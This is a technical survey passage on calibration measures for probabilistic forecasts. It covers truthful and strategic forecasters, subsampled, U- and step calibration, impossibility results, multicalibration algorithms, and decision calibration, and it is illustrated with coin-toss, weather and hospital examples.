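A forecaster who sees each outcome before making her next forecast can offset bad luck with later misreports. Haghtalab and colleagues weaken the incentive to do this by scoring only a random half of the rounds. She still knows how far her whole record is out of balance, but not which errors will count, so she can't reliably cancel them.

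### Subsampled smooth calibration error

Their measure applies the smooth calibration error to random samples of the record:

subsampled smooth calibration error (total over T rounds) = average over S of max_f Σ_{t in S} f(v_t)(y_t − v_t)

Here S is a random set that contains each round with probability 1/2, and f ranges over the same gradually changing weights as before. The measure is the average over all possible sets, so the same record always gets the same score.

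In the three-round blocks with 10,000 coin tosses, cancelling cut the smooth calibration error from about 40 to 0. Under the subsampled version, the truthful and the strategic forecaster both have an error of about 28. The truthful forecaster has about 5,000 tosses in the sample, and the number of heads differs from its expected value by 28 on average. The strategic forecaster predicted 50% for 10,000 events and 10,000 non-events, but a random sample rarely contains equal numbers of each, and the typical error is also 28.

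Haghtalab and colleagues prove that the measure is complete and sound, and that truthful forecasting is optimal up to a constant factor for every process, including those with linked outcomes. They do not give a value for the constant, but it must be above 1. Suppose a forecaster predicts 10,000 fair coin tosses and cancels her errors perfectly. The random sampling alone still gives her an error of about 20, compared with 28 for the truthful forecaster. This reduces her error by about 30%, whereas under the smooth calibration error she would remove nearly all of it.

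### Why no strategy does much better than the truth

The proof compares both forecasters with a quantity that neither of them controls. It is simplest when the events are independent:

1. Let σ be the standard deviation of the number of events, √(Σ p_t(1 − p_t)). For 10,000 fair coins, σ is 50.
2. The truthful forecaster's expected error is at most a constant times σ, apart from a small correction. If all the weights were equal, her error would be the overall imbalance, which is at most σ on average. The weights may vary with the forecast, but only gradually, and this raises the bound by no more than a constant factor.
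3. Every other forecaster's expected error is at least a constant times σ. Whatever she announces, her forecast misses the outcome by at least 0.5 with probability at least p_t(1 − p_t). She should therefore expect about σ² large misses. Each has an even chance of entering the sample, so the sampled total varies by about √(σ²) = σ, even if the misses cancel perfectly in the full record.

Step 2 is harder when the true probabilities depend on past outcomes, because the total variance then depends on those outcomes too. For example, a process might toss coins until heads are well ahead, then produce outcomes with no randomness at all. Haghtalab and colleagues divide the record into stretches, each with about twice the variance of the one before, then bound the error in each stretch and add up the bounds. In the general proof, σ becomes roughly the average of the square root of the total variance.

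A forecaster who knows nothing can still score well on this measure. Haghtalab and colleagues show that she can keep her error over T outcomes below a constant times √T against any adversary, without randomising. An expert predicting fair coin flips can improve on this by at most a constant factor.

### Measures that protect decision-makers

Forecasts with a small smooth calibration error can still be unsafe to act on. Suppose a forecaster announces 49.9% on 500 rainy days and 50.1% on 500 dry days. Changing every forecast to 50% would make her perfectly calibrated, so her distance from calibration is at most 1. But someone who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50% makes the wrong choice on all 1,000 days. They would have been right on half of those days if they had ignored the forecasts and always carried one.

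Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, proposed a measure that catches such failures. It compares the forecaster with someone who announced the overall frequency of events, β, in every round:

U-calibration error = max over ℓ of [ Σ_t ℓ(v_t, y_t) − Σ_t ℓ(β, y_t) ]

The maximum is over all proper scoring rules ℓ whose penalties lie between −1 and 1. The expression in brackets is the forecaster's regret under ℓ, so the U-calibration error is her largest regret under any such rule.

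The measure protects readers because each reader's decision problem defines a proper scoring rule. The reader takes the action that would be best if the forecast were correct, and the rule's penalty is minus the resulting payoff. Forecasting the true probability leads to the action with the highest expected payoff, so the rule is proper. If the U-calibration error is small, no reader with payoffs between −1 and 1 could have gained much by taking one fixed action throughout instead of following the forecasts. Kleinberg and colleagues also give a randomised algorithm that keeps the expected error below a constant times √T on any sequence, which no algorithm can do for ECE.

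Kleinberg and colleagues show that the U-calibration error can be estimated without checking every rule, because a simpler quantity, the V-calibration error, is always between half the U-calibration error and the whole of it. The simpler quantity covers only readers who act when the forecast passes some threshold α. Such a reader has cause for regret if events happened more often than α when the forecast was below α, or less often than α when it was above. The V-calibration error is twice the largest such excess or shortfall, counted in events. In the umbrella example, with α at 50%, it rained on all 500 days with a lower forecast, 250 more than a 50% rate would give, so the V-calibration error is 500.

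A forecaster can lower her V-calibration error by making later errors cancel earlier ones. Suppose she predicts 10,000 fair coin tosses followed by 10,000 certain events. If she truthfully announces 50% and then 100%, her expected error is about 40. If she instead announces 62.5% for the tosses, about 1,250 fewer events occur than she forecast. She then keeps announcing 62.5% for roughly 3,300 of the certain events, until they make up the shortfall. Her expected error with this strategy stays below a constant, however long the record is. In this example, scoring a random half of the rounds reduces her advantage to a constant factor.

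### Two faults that sampling does not repair

Two other ways to game U-calibration survive the sampling, as Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, show.

A tiny change in a forecast can move it across a reader's threshold, so the U-calibration error can jump. Qiao and Zhao exploit this with a process whose probabilities stay close to 50%. The chance of rain rises slightly after each rainy day and falls slightly after each dry day, and each change is half the size of the previous one.

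| Day | True chance of rain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Rain |
| 2 | 50.5% | Dry |
| 3 | 50.25% | Dry |
| 4 | 50.125% | Rain |
| 5 | 50.1875% | – |

On both rainy days, the chance was below 50.1875%, and on both dry days it was above. Some threshold always separates rainy days from dry days in this way, because the later changes are too small to undo an earlier one. If the forecaster is truthful, a reader using that threshold would therefore have been wrong every day. Over 10,000 days with a much smaller first change, her V-calibration error is about 5,000 if she is truthful and about 80 if she announces 50% every day.

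No reader could have expected to be harmed in this way, because which threshold causes harm depends on the weather. A truthful report is best for each reader considered separately, but not when the measure selects the worst-affected reader after the outcomes are known.

A forecaster can lower her V-calibration error by exaggerating her uncertainty. Suppose the chance of rain is 20% on 5,000 days and 80% on another 5,000. If she forecasts truthfully, her error is about 40, because the observed frequencies of rain differ from 20% and 80% by chance. If she announces 40% and 60% instead, her error is practically zero. Readers with thresholds just above 40% stay at home when the forecast is 40%, and they would regret it only if it rained on more than 40% of those days, which is extremely unlikely when the true chance is 20%.

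This hedging can harm other readers without affecting the measure. Someone who acts whenever the forecast is 30% or more now acts every day, including the 5,000 days when the chance is only 20%. He does no worse than he would with a constant forecast of 50%, so he has no regret by this standard, but truthful forecasts would have served him better.

### Step calibration

Qiao and Zhao propose a stricter measure:

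step calibration error (total over T rounds) = max_α | Σ_{t: v_t ≤ α} (y_t − v_t) |

To compute step calibration error, an analyst sorts the rounds by forecast, keeps a running total of outcomes minus forecasts, and takes the largest absolute value the total reaches, checking it only after adding all rounds with the same forecast. The averaged two-bin error also splits the forecasts at a threshold, but averages over thresholds instead of using the one with the largest error.

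The measure compares outcomes with the forecasts instead of the reader's threshold, which removes the reward for exaggerated uncertainty. The hedging forecaster's 40% forecasts implied 2,000 rainy days, but it rained on about 1,000, so her error is about 1,000. The truthful forecaster's error is a few dozen.

Step calibration error is complete and sound, and it is always at least one eighth of the U-calibration error, so a low value guarantees low regret for every reader who acts on the forecasts. To deter cancelling, Qiao and Zhao again average the error over random halves of the rounds. Truthful forecasting is then optimal up to a constant factor when events are independent. If these events are sorted by their true probability, the running total of a truthful forecaster's errors is a random walk, and its largest value is usually within a constant factor of its typical final value. No forecaster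 can do much better, because the step calibration error of each sample is at least as large as the sample's overall imbalance.

The guarantee fails for the process in the table, where each probability depends on past outcomes. Qiao and Zhao prove that this failure is unavoidable for any complete measure that protects every reader, meaning one that is always at least a fixed fraction of the U-calibration error. If the changes in the table are small enough, the process is almost indistinguishable from fair coin tosses, so a complete measure must give a low error to someone who announces 50% every day. But the truthful forecasts still leave some reader wrong every day in hindsight, so a measure that protects every reader must give those forecasts an error proportional to T. The subsampled smooth calibration error is complete and approximately truthful, so it cannot protect every reader.

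The conflict largely disappears if the probabilities are slightly random. Suppose an adversary chooses an interval of width c for each day's chance of rain, but the exact value is drawn at random from that interval, and the forecaster sees it before forecasting. The adversary can no longer set each probability precisely enough to separate rainy days from dry ones. Qiao and Zhao show that truthful forecasting is then optimal under the subsampled step error up to a factor proportional to √(log(1/c)), plus a term that grows only as a power of log(T/c). The factor grows slowly as the interval narrows. Using natural logs, √(log(1/c)) is about 2.1 when c is one percentage point and 3.7 when c is one millionth. Ordinary forecasting probably meets this condition, since small, unpredictable pieces of evidence affect the probabilities.

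### Why exact truthfulness is impossible

Haghtalab and colleagues left open whether a complete and sound measure could be exactly truthful in the sequential setting. Gokul and colleagues prove that none can be, even if the outcomes are independent.

In one example, a forecaster predicts ten fair coin tosses, where heads counts as an event, followed by ten certain events. With probability 1/1,024, every toss comes up tails. If she then truthfully announces 100% for the certain events, her forecasts of 50% are matched with ten non-events and no events, and her total ECE is 5. If she keeps announcing 50% instead, those forecasts are matched with ten events and ten non-events, and her total ECE is 0. By misreporting only in this case, she lowers her expected error by 5/1,024. Longer versions of the example reward misreporting under any complete and sound measure that ignores the order of the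 rounds.

A measure that considers the order could penalise her for a record with ten non-events followed by ten events. To rule out such measures too, Gokul and colleagues use a hybrid argument, which changes one record into another a round at a time. They compare two sources of forecasts and outcomes, both based on fair coin tosses:

- The calibrated source announces 50% every time.
- The miscalibrated source announces 100% when the toss is heads and 50% when it is tails, so the event never happens after a 50% forecast.

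The proof then goes as follows:

1. For long enough records, any complete and sound measure gives the miscalibrated source a higher expected error than the calibrated one.
2. Start with T rounds from the calibrated source and replace them one at a time, from the first to the last, with rounds from the miscalibrated source. The expected error is higher at the end than at the start, so at least one replacement must raise it. Call the replaced round m.
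3. The two sources differ in round m only when the event happens. The calibrated source then has a forecast of 50%, and the miscalibrated one has 100%. So after at least one possible history of the first m − 1 rounds, a forecast of 50% for an event that happens gives a lower expected error than a forecast of 100%.
4. Construct a process that can produce this history. Use a fair coin wherever the history has a forecast of 50% and a certain event wherever it has 100%. Make the event in round m certain, and use fair coins for all later rounds.
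5. The forecaster tells the truth except when this history occurs. She then announces 50% in round m, although she knows that the event will happen. The history has a positive probability, so her overall expected error is lower than the truthful forecaster's.

Under total ECE, four rounds are enough to see this.

| Rounds from the miscalibrated source | Expected total ECE |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
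| First | 0.75 |
| First two | 0.75 |
| First three | 0.8125 |
| All four | 1 |

The last replacement raises the error, so the forecaster can lower the error by misreporting in round 4. This can happen when three fair coin tosses are followed by a certain event. If all three tosses come up tails, announcing 50% for the certain event gives a total ECE of 1, while announcing 100% gives 1.5.

Gokul and colleagues show that exact truthfulness, now required for linked outcomes too, also conflicts with the weaker definitions of completeness and soundness that Haghtalab and colleagues use, which test mainly constant forecasts. If events happen 75% of the time, for instance, a truthful measure can give a constant 50% forecast at most three times the expected error of a constant 75% forecast. So if the correct forecast's error per round approaches zero, the wrong forecast's must too. Gokul and colleagues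 also report that Pahan Dewasurendra independently proved related impossibility results in two 2026 manuscripts. His results, too, require truthfulness for linked outcomes, and they use definitions of completeness and soundness consistent with those of Haghtalab and colleagues.

The remaining incentive can be very small, because the forecaster has to wait for a rare history. For fair coins, the hybrid argument guarantees a gain of only 2^(2−T)/T times the difference between the two sources' expected errors. Low-probability events give a better bound, since a long run without one is less unusual. This bound shows that the largest possible gain must shrink more slowly than any fixed exponential rate, such as 0.99^T.

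### Making the incentive almost vanish

Gokul and colleagues also describe a repair that comes close to this limit. It takes a complete and sound measure, such as the smooth calibration error per round, and changes it in two steps.

One method is to subtract a threshold τ from the measured error and count any negative result as zero. The threshold is larger than the error a truthful forecaster is likely to get by chance, so she almost always scores zero. Let V be the average of p_t(1 − p_t), which is her expected squared error per round. The method requires a base measure for which her expected error above the threshold is at most ηV, where η is a small number that does not depend on the process. Since V is at most 1/4 and no score is below zero, no misreport can lower her expected score by more than η/4.

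This limits the absolute gain but not the relative one. A strategic forecaster might score zero while the truthful forecaster's expected error is tiny but positive, so the ratio of the truthful error to the strategic one would be infinite.

**Add a little squared error.** The final measure is

repaired error = max(error − τ, 0) + λ × average squared error

where λ is a small weight. The truthful forecaster's expected score is at most ηV + λV. Every other forecaster's expected squared error is at least V, so she scores at least λV. The ratio is therefore at most

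(ηV + λV) / λV = 1 + η/λ.

If V is zero, every outcome is certain and the truthful forecaster scores zero. Squared error alone is not complete, but here its weight and τ both approach zero as the record grows, so the repaired measure remains complete and sound.

For the smooth calibration error, Gokul and colleagues set both τ and λ to T^(−α), where α is between 0 and 1/2. For long enough records, the factor is then at most 1 + exp(−T^(1−2α)/64). When α is small, this bound approaches 1 almost exponentially fast as T grows. The same method works for distance from calibration and interval calibration error.

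Their bound for Laplace-kernel calibration error, which is closely related to smooth calibration error, is explicit enough to calculate numerical values from. It allows η = Q × exp(−Q/4), where Q = Tτ² must be at least 4. The table sets τ = λ.

| Rounds | Threshold and weight | Average chance error of a truthful forecaster, at most | Truth is optimal up to a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 2.0 |
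| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 1.00000001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 10.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 1.0000001 |

Doubling the threshold lowers the guaranteed limit on the gain from misreporting to almost zero, but the threshold is then at least 20 times the error expected from chance.

### What a vanishing incentive means in practice

A possible gain of one part in a hundred million is too small to influence anyone, since working out the best misreport would take more effort than the gain is worth. But the high threshold that makes the gain so small also makes the measure less sensitive to miscalibration. Suppose a forecaster announces 55% for each of 10,000 fair coin tosses. Her calibration error is about 0.05 per round, which is below the threshold of 0.1, so only the squared-error term counts against her. She scores 0.02525, which is 1% more than the truthful forecaster's 0.025.

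Below the threshold, the repaired measure is squared error multiplied by a small weight, and this is the only incentive to be truthful. In the three-round blocks, the strategic forecaster's squared error is twice the truthful forecaster's, so her score is also twice as high. But the small weight makes the penalty for misreporting small in absolute terms. For the broadcaster that announces a 20% chance of rain when it believes 5%, a weight of 0.1 cuts the penalty per forecast from 0.0225 to 0.00225. Since the repaired measure is complete and nearly truthful, it cannot protect every reader either.

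The guarantee also assumes that the forecaster knows the true probabilities. It holds only on average over all histories, so misreporting may still benefit her greatly after an unlucky one. Such histories are extremely rare if she knows the probabilities, but they may be common if her model is wrong.

For example, suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 50% and announces it for 5,000 days, but it rains on 80% of them. She then realises her mistake, with 5,000 days left and a true chance of 80%. Under the repaired Laplace-kernel measure, with τ and λ both at 0.1, she gets a final score of about 0.071 if she announces 80% from then on. If she announces 90% instead, her new errors partly offset the old ones, and her score falls to about 0.043. She can therefore cut her score by almost 40% by misreporting a probability she now knows.

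## Multicalibration: checking calibration inside many groups

If calibration is measured only over the whole record, a forecaster can offset an error on one kind of day with the opposite error on another. Multicalibration prevents this by requiring calibration within every group in a chosen family.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced multicalibration to prevent discrimination, not to catch strategic forecasters. They describe a lender that predicts whether people will repay a mortgage. In one community few people are likely to repay, so the lender gives everyone there the same low probability and concentrates on finding good customers elsewhere. If that probability equals the community's average repayment rate, the forecasts are calibrated within the community, but its creditworthy members don't get loans because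 the lender has pooled them with everyone else through neglect. Requiring calibration among the creditworthy members too would prevent this, provided the data can identify them.

### The definition

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues call forecasts α-calibrated on a group if, for every forecast value v, the average true probability among the members who received v is within α of v. They allow a fraction α of the group to be left out, mainly to handle forecast values that very few members received. Forecasts are α-multicalibrated on a family of groups if they are α-calibrated on every group in it.

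The groups may overlap, and they don't have to be defined by race, sex or any other sensitive attribute. A family of groups might contain every group that four yes/no attributes can describe. It cannot contain every possible set of people, because then only perfect forecasts would pass.

Later work replaced sets of people with group functions. A group function g(x, v) is a weight between 0 and 1 that says how far a case with context x and forecast v counts towards the group, where the context is what the forecaster knows about the case beforehand. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) gives the general form for a sequence of T rounds. The bias at forecast value v within group g is

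B(v, g) = Σ_{t: v_t = v} g(x_t, v_t)(y_t − v_t)

and the error for a family of groups G is

multicalibration error (total over T rounds) = max_{g in G} Σ_v |B(v, g)|

If the only group function equals 1 for every case, this is the ordinary total ECE. A group is prediction-independent if g depends only on the context, as in the original definition, and prediction-dependent if g also depends on the forecast.

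### The three-round blocks again

In the three-round blocks, a strategic forecaster used rounds with a known outcome to offset the result of each coin toss, and her total ECE was 0. Suppose the tester adds one group for each position in the block. Over 30,000 rounds, the expected errors are roughly as follows.

| Group | Truthful forecaster | Strategic forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 40 | 0 |
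| First position (coin toss) | 40 | 40 |
| Second position (never happens) | 0 | 2,500 |
| Third position (always happens) | 0 | 2,500 |
| Multicalibration error | 40 | 2,520 |

The strategic forecaster announces 50% in the second position whenever the toss comes up 1, which is about 5,000 times. The event never happens there, so each forecast adds 0.5 to the error. In the third position she makes about 5,000 errors of the same size in the other direction. The errors cancel across the whole record but not within either group. The maximum is slightly above 2,500 because the tosses rarely split evenly, which makes one group's error a little larger.

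Because the event never happens in the second position, the error in that group is the sum of the forecasts there. To keep that error to 40 over 10,000 rounds, a forecaster's forecasts must average no more than 0.4%. With the extra groups, she therefore has to reveal what she knows about these rounds.

This defence works only if the tester knows that position matters, and it does not stop forecasters from pooling within a position. In the earlier variant where each toss uses a coin with its own probability, the truthful forecaster's error of at least 2,500 is all in the first-position group. If those probabilities average 50%, a forecaster who announces 50% for every toss and tells the truth in the other two positions has an error of about 40.

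### Multiaccuracy

A weaker requirement, multiaccuracy, ignores which forecast each case received. It asks only that the forecasts be right on average in each group, so the error for a prediction-independent group g is

| Σ_t g(x_t)(y_t − v_t) |

Multiaccuracy would also have caught the strategic forecaster, because her errors in the second position all have the same sign. But it misses errors that cancel inside a group. Suppose a hospital predicts complications for four equally large sets of patients, and the groups are city patients, country patients, patients over 60, and patients aged 60 or under.

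| Patients | True probability | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| City, over 60 | 90% | 100% |
| City, 60 or under | 50% | 40% |
| Country, over 60 | 50% | 40% |
| Country, 60 or under | 10% | 20% |

In every group, the forecast is 10 points too high for one set of patients and 10 points too low for another. The forecasts are therefore perfectly multiaccurate, even though they are all wrong. Multicalibration detects the problem because only 90% of the city patients with a 100% forecast have complications.

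*The Scope of Multicalibration* (Noarov and Roth, 2023) describes a hierarchy of conditions with multiaccuracy at the bottom and multicalibration at the top. The conditions in between depend on the forecast only through weights that change smoothly with it. They can be easier to achieve than multicalibration and keep some of its benefits.

### The patching algorithm

In the batch setting, an analyst can make forecasts multicalibrated by repeatedly correcting them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm works like this:

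1. Start by forecasting 50% for everyone.
2. Look for a group and a forecast value for which the average outcome differs from the forecast by more than a tolerance α. Skip combinations that contain too few people.
3. Shift the forecasts of those people by the difference.
4. Repeat until no such combination is left.

The next table applies this to the hospital's patients with a tolerance of 0.1, assuming the analyst can measure the averages exactly.

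| Stage | City, over 60 | City, 60 or under | Country, over 60 | Country, 60 or under | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| After correcting city and country | 70% | 70% | 30% | 30% | 0.21 |
| After correcting over 60 | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 0.19 |
| After correcting 60 or under | 90% | 50% | 50% | 10% | 0.17 |

Each stage takes two shifts because it involves two groups or two forecast values. The forecasts reach the true probabilities in this example, but they don't always. If city and country were the only groups, the algorithm would stop at forecasts of 70% and 30%, without distinguishing old patients from young ones.

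One correction can undo another, as when the forecast for younger city patients went from 50% to 70% and back to 50%. The algorithm still stops eventually, because every correction lowers the squared error by at least a fixed amount and the squared error can't fall below zero.

Suppose n of the N people in the population belong to the group and have forecast v, and their average true probability is v + δ. Shifting their forecasts to v + δ reduces the total squared distance from the true probabilities by

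Σ [(p_i − v)² − (p_i − v − δ)²] = 2δ Σ (p_i − v) − nδ² = 2nδ² − nδ² = nδ².

The squared error per person therefore falls by δ² times the share of the population whose forecasts were shifted. The first correction moved the forecasts for half the patients by 0.2, which lowered the squared error per person by 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02.

The algorithm shifts forecasts only if δ is larger than α in absolute value and the shifted people make up at least a share β of the population. Each shift then lowers the average squared distance between the forecasts and the true probabilities by more than βα². If all forecasts start at 50%, this average is at most 1/4 at the start. It can't fall below zero, so the algorithm makes at most 1/(4βα²) shifts.

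This bound is often very loose. If α is 0.1, every group contains at least 10% of the population, and the algorithm skips combinations that contain less than 1% of their group, then β is 0.001 and the bound is 25,000 shifts, whereas the hospital example needed six.

The bound does not depend on the number of groups. Even with millions of groups, the finished forecasting rule is a limited list of corrections, so it is quick to apply to new cases.

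In practice, the analyst must estimate the averages from a sample of outcomes. The combinations she checks depend on earlier corrections, which came from the same sample, so she could fit chance patterns. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduce this risk with a technique from differential privacy, a field that limits how much an answer reveals about individual data points. The algorithm submits its current forecast for a combination and receives a noisy correction only if the forecast is clearly off. Multiaccuracy avoids this problem because the analyst can list all the averages she needs before she starts.

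### Searching for a violated group

The number of groups affects how long each shift takes to find, but not how many shifts there are. With 100 yes/no attributes, about 63 million groups can be defined by the values of four attributes. Checking each group in turn would be slow, and for larger families of groups it would be impossible.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues turn the search into a learning problem. The analyst first makes sure that forecast v is calibrated across all the people who receive it. She then labels each of them with half the difference between forecast and outcome (forecast minus outcome), and everyone else with 0. If the forecast is too high inside some group, it must be too low by the same total among the other people with that forecast, so group membership, coded as 1 for members and −1 for everyone else, is positively correlated with the labels. If the forecast is too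 low inside the group, she reverses the signs of the labels.

The analyst can now use a weak agnostic learner, an algorithm that finds a function correlated with the labels whenever some group in the family is correlated strongly enough with them. "Agnostic" means that the labels need not follow any simple rule, and "weak" means that the function may have a much smaller correlation than the best group. Even if the function doesn't describe a group in the family, shifting the forecasts slightly against it lowers the squared error. The proof that the procedure stops therefore still works, but with a smaller guaranteed gain per shift.

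Conversely, a fast method for multicalibration would provide a fast weak agnostic learner. Suppose a set of labels averages close to zero overall but is correlated with membership of some large group. Predictions that are multicalibrated on the family must reflect the labels' average inside that group, so the signs of the predictions are correlated with the labels too. The two problems are therefore about equally hard, and researchers consider agnostic learning very hard in general. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no algorithm can achieve multicalibration for every family in less time than some fixed power of the number of groups. A tester looking for the worst group in a large family faces the same kind of search.

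### Forecasting in sequence as a game with many objectives

In the sequential setting, the forecaster cannot go back and correct old forecasts. Lee, Noarov and colleagues (2022), in *Online Minimax Multiobjective Optimization*, treat her problem as a game in which she has to keep many totals small at once. They divide the forecasts into n bins. For each group and bin, one total records how far events have exceeded the forecasts, and another records how far they have fallen short. With |G| groups there are 2|G|n totals. Each round goes as follows:

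1. The forecaster sees the context, so she knows which groups the case belongs to.
2. She gives each total a weight that grows exponentially with its current size, so the worst totals count most.
3. She chooses a forecast, at random if necessary, for which the expected change in the weighted sum is at most a small amount, whatever the outcome.

Step 3 is always possible because, as in Hart's minimax proof, announcing the true probability would keep every total from growing much on average, whichever groups the case belonged to.

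She can also find a suitable forecast directly by forecast hedging. She uses the difference between the weights for "too many events" and "too few events" across the groups that contain the case, instead of the gap at each forecast value.

Lee and colleagues prove that the largest expected total, divided by T, is at most a small rounding term plus 4√(ln(2|G|n)/T). With ten bins and a million rounds, the second term is 0.0126 for 1,000 groups and 0.0164 for a million groups, an increase of only about 30%.

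Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration*, show that batch and sequential algorithms are different ways of playing the same game, in which a forecaster chooses forecasts and an opponent chooses which errors to penalise. In batch methods like the patching algorithm, the opponent always picks a badly violated group, and the forecaster adjusts gradually. In the sequential algorithm, the opponent gradually moves weight towards the largest errors, and the forecaster makes the best reply to the current weights.

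Like the guarantees for ordinary calibration, this one holds for every sequence of outcomes, so a forecaster who starts with no knowledge can pass, though she may have to learn something to do so. In the three-round blocks with position groups, for example, she can pass only if she learns to announce almost 0% in the second position.

### How small the sequential error can be

Lee and colleagues' bound limits the error in each bin separately, whereas the multicalibration error defined above adds up the errors at all forecast values. Converting earlier bounds of this kind gave a total error of about T^(3/4). Two later algorithms reduce it to about

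T^(2/3) × √(log |G|)

apart from constants and factors that are logarithmic in T.

*High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2023) gives a method that keeps forecasts nearly unbiased on any list of conditions that depend on the context and the forecast. If a condition applies in n rounds, the total bias over those rounds is about √n, up to logarithmic factors. For multicalibration, each condition combines a group with one of about m forecast values. The errors in a group then add up to at most about √(mT), and balancing this against the rounding error, as in Hart's proof, again gives T^(2/3).

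Ghuge, Muthukumar and Singla (2025), in *Improved and Oracle-Efficient Online ℓ1-Multicalibration*, reach a similar bound with a simpler algorithm. It runs a separate learning procedure for each group and gives more weight to the groups that have been hardest to calibrate. The factor √(log |G|) is about 2.6 for 1,000 groups and 3.7 for a million.

This algorithm's running time grows in proportion to the number of groups, so Ghuge and colleagues offer a second version for large families of groups. It calls a search routine once per round to find the worst group. Its total error is about T^(3/4), compared with T^(7/8) for an earlier method that needed a more powerful routine. The second version works for groups that a case is either in or out of, and it needs assumptions about the contexts, such as the forecaster knowing them in advance. According to *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration*,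 more recent work has also reached the T^(2/3) rate with a search routine.

The same paper proves that the exponent 2/3 cannot be improved in general. It can be improved slightly for a small, fixed family of groups if each case is either fully in or fully out of each group and membership does not depend on the prediction. The forecaster runs a separate copy of the best ordinary calibration algorithm for each combination of groups that a case can belong to. With the three position groups, she needs three copies, each handling 10,000 of the 30,000 rounds. Each group's error is at most the sum of the copies' errors, which grows at the same rate as the error in ordinary calibration. The best known exponent for ordinary calibration is slightly below 2/3.

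This shortcut fails if the number of combinations grows too quickly with T. It also fails if the groups depend on the forecast, because the forecaster must choose a copy before she has a forecast, but she needs the forecast to tell which groups the case belongs to.

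## Groups built from prediction values

Groups that depend on the forecast are harder to satisfy, but they let a tester check things that groups based on context alone cannot, such as whether the forecasts were right on the days when the predicted chance of rain was high enough to justify carrying an umbrella. A tester can define these groups using the forecaster's own predictions, the actions those predictions lead to, or a rival's predictions.

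A group function that depends only on the forecast adds nothing to ECE. ECE already measures the gap at each forecast value separately, and the group function multiplies each gap by a weight between 0 and 1, which cannot increase it. Dependence on the forecast matters when the group function also depends on the context, or when the tester adds up errors across forecast values before taking the absolute value.

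### Weights on the forecaster's own values

Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra called a group function g(x, v) a "forecast-based checking rule" if it is always 0 or 1 and may depend on the forecast. In the hospital example, such a rule might select city patients when the forecast is 40% and patients over 60 when it is 20%. The rule can then add up errors that affect different patients at different forecast values. These rules cannot detect pooling among cases that none of them separates, and a forecaster with no knowledge can pass many of them at once.

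Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, use weights that need less data. They multiply a context group c(x) by a weight w(v) and add up the errors at all forecast values:

weighted error (total over T rounds) = | Σ_t c(x_t) w(v_t)(y_t − v_t) |

The weights determine how strict the check is. Several measures from earlier sections fit the same pattern, apart from constant factors, when everyone is in a single group.

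| Weights w(v) | Name of the condition | Measure when the only group is everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Multiaccuracy | Overall imbalance |
| 1 and v | Degree-2 multicalibration | – |
| Powers of v up to v^(k−1) | Degree-k multicalibration | – |
| Any weights that change gradually | Smooth multicalibration | Smooth calibration error |
| 1 up to a threshold, 0 above it | – | Step calibration error |
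| 1 in one narrow interval, 0 elsewhere | Full multicalibration | Largest error in any bin |

The hospital's multiaccurate forecasts fail the degree-2 check. City patients had forecasts of 100% and 40% but true probabilities of 90% and 50%. When each error is weighted by its forecast, w(v) = v, the average is (1 × (−0.1) + 0.4 × 0.1)/2 = −0.03, so the errors no longer cancel.

The degree-2 condition rules out this kind of overconfidence in general. If the weighted errors in a group average zero, the average of v × p equals the average of v². The average of (p − v)² then equals the average of p² minus the average of v². A squared distance cannot be negative, so the forecasts cannot be more spread out than the true probabilities. The city patients' forecasts violate the condition, because their average v² is 0.58 and their average p² is 0.53.

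Other errors still go undetected. Suppose a group has three equally large parts with forecasts of 20%, 50% and 80%, and true probabilities of 25%, 40% and 85%. The errors are +5, −10 and +5 points, which cancel both when the weights are all 1 and when they equal the forecasts. Degree-3 weights would detect these errors, but no degree detects pooling within a group.

### Groups defined by the action a forecast triggers

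Suppose a reader follows a rule that turns a forecast v into an action δ(v). The tester can put all rounds that lead to the same action a into one group:

error for action a (total over T rounds) = | Σ_{t: δ(v_t) = a} (y_t − v_t) |

*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced decision calibration, which is based on this idea. The definition requires the loss a reader expects from the forecasts alone to equal the loss he actually suffers on average. This must hold for every loss function in a chosen class and for every decision rule that is best for some loss in that class. For a yes/no event, zero error in every action group is enough to meet the definition.

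The groups protect the reader because an action's average loss in a group depends only on how often the event happens there. If the forecasts are right on average in the group, that frequency equals the average forecast. The reader's action looked best at each forecast in the group, so it also looked best at the average forecast and was therefore the best single action for those rounds. This means he has no swap regret. He also knows in advance what loss to expect, which is useful if outcomes arrive late or never become known, as with some hospital patients.

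In the earlier example, the forecast was 49.9% on 500 rainy days and 50.1% on 500 dry days. The "no umbrella" group contains the 500 rainy days, but its forecasts implied only 249.5, so its error is 250.5.

The protection covers only the decisions the tester considered. Suppose it rains on 70 of 100 days with a 60% forecast and on 80 of 100 days with a 90% forecast. The umbrella carrier acts on all 200 days, and the forecasts correctly implied 150 rainy days. But someone who acts only at 85% or more will act on the 90% days, when it rained only 80% of the time. Zhao and colleagues also exclude readers who combine the forecast with other information about the case, because protecting them requires groups that depend on that information too. A forecaster can also still steer a reader by pooling.

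With two actions there are only two groups to check, however many forecast values there are. This matters most when there are many possible labels, because calibration for every full list of probabilities can require an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of labels. Zhao and colleagues give a method that protects everyone who chooses among a limited number of actions, and the data it needs grows only polynomially. They also show which readers the usual weaker checks protect. For instance, calibration of the top label protects a reader who must either name a label or say "I don't know".

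Decision calibration needs little data, but *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that it is computationally inefficient even for two actions.

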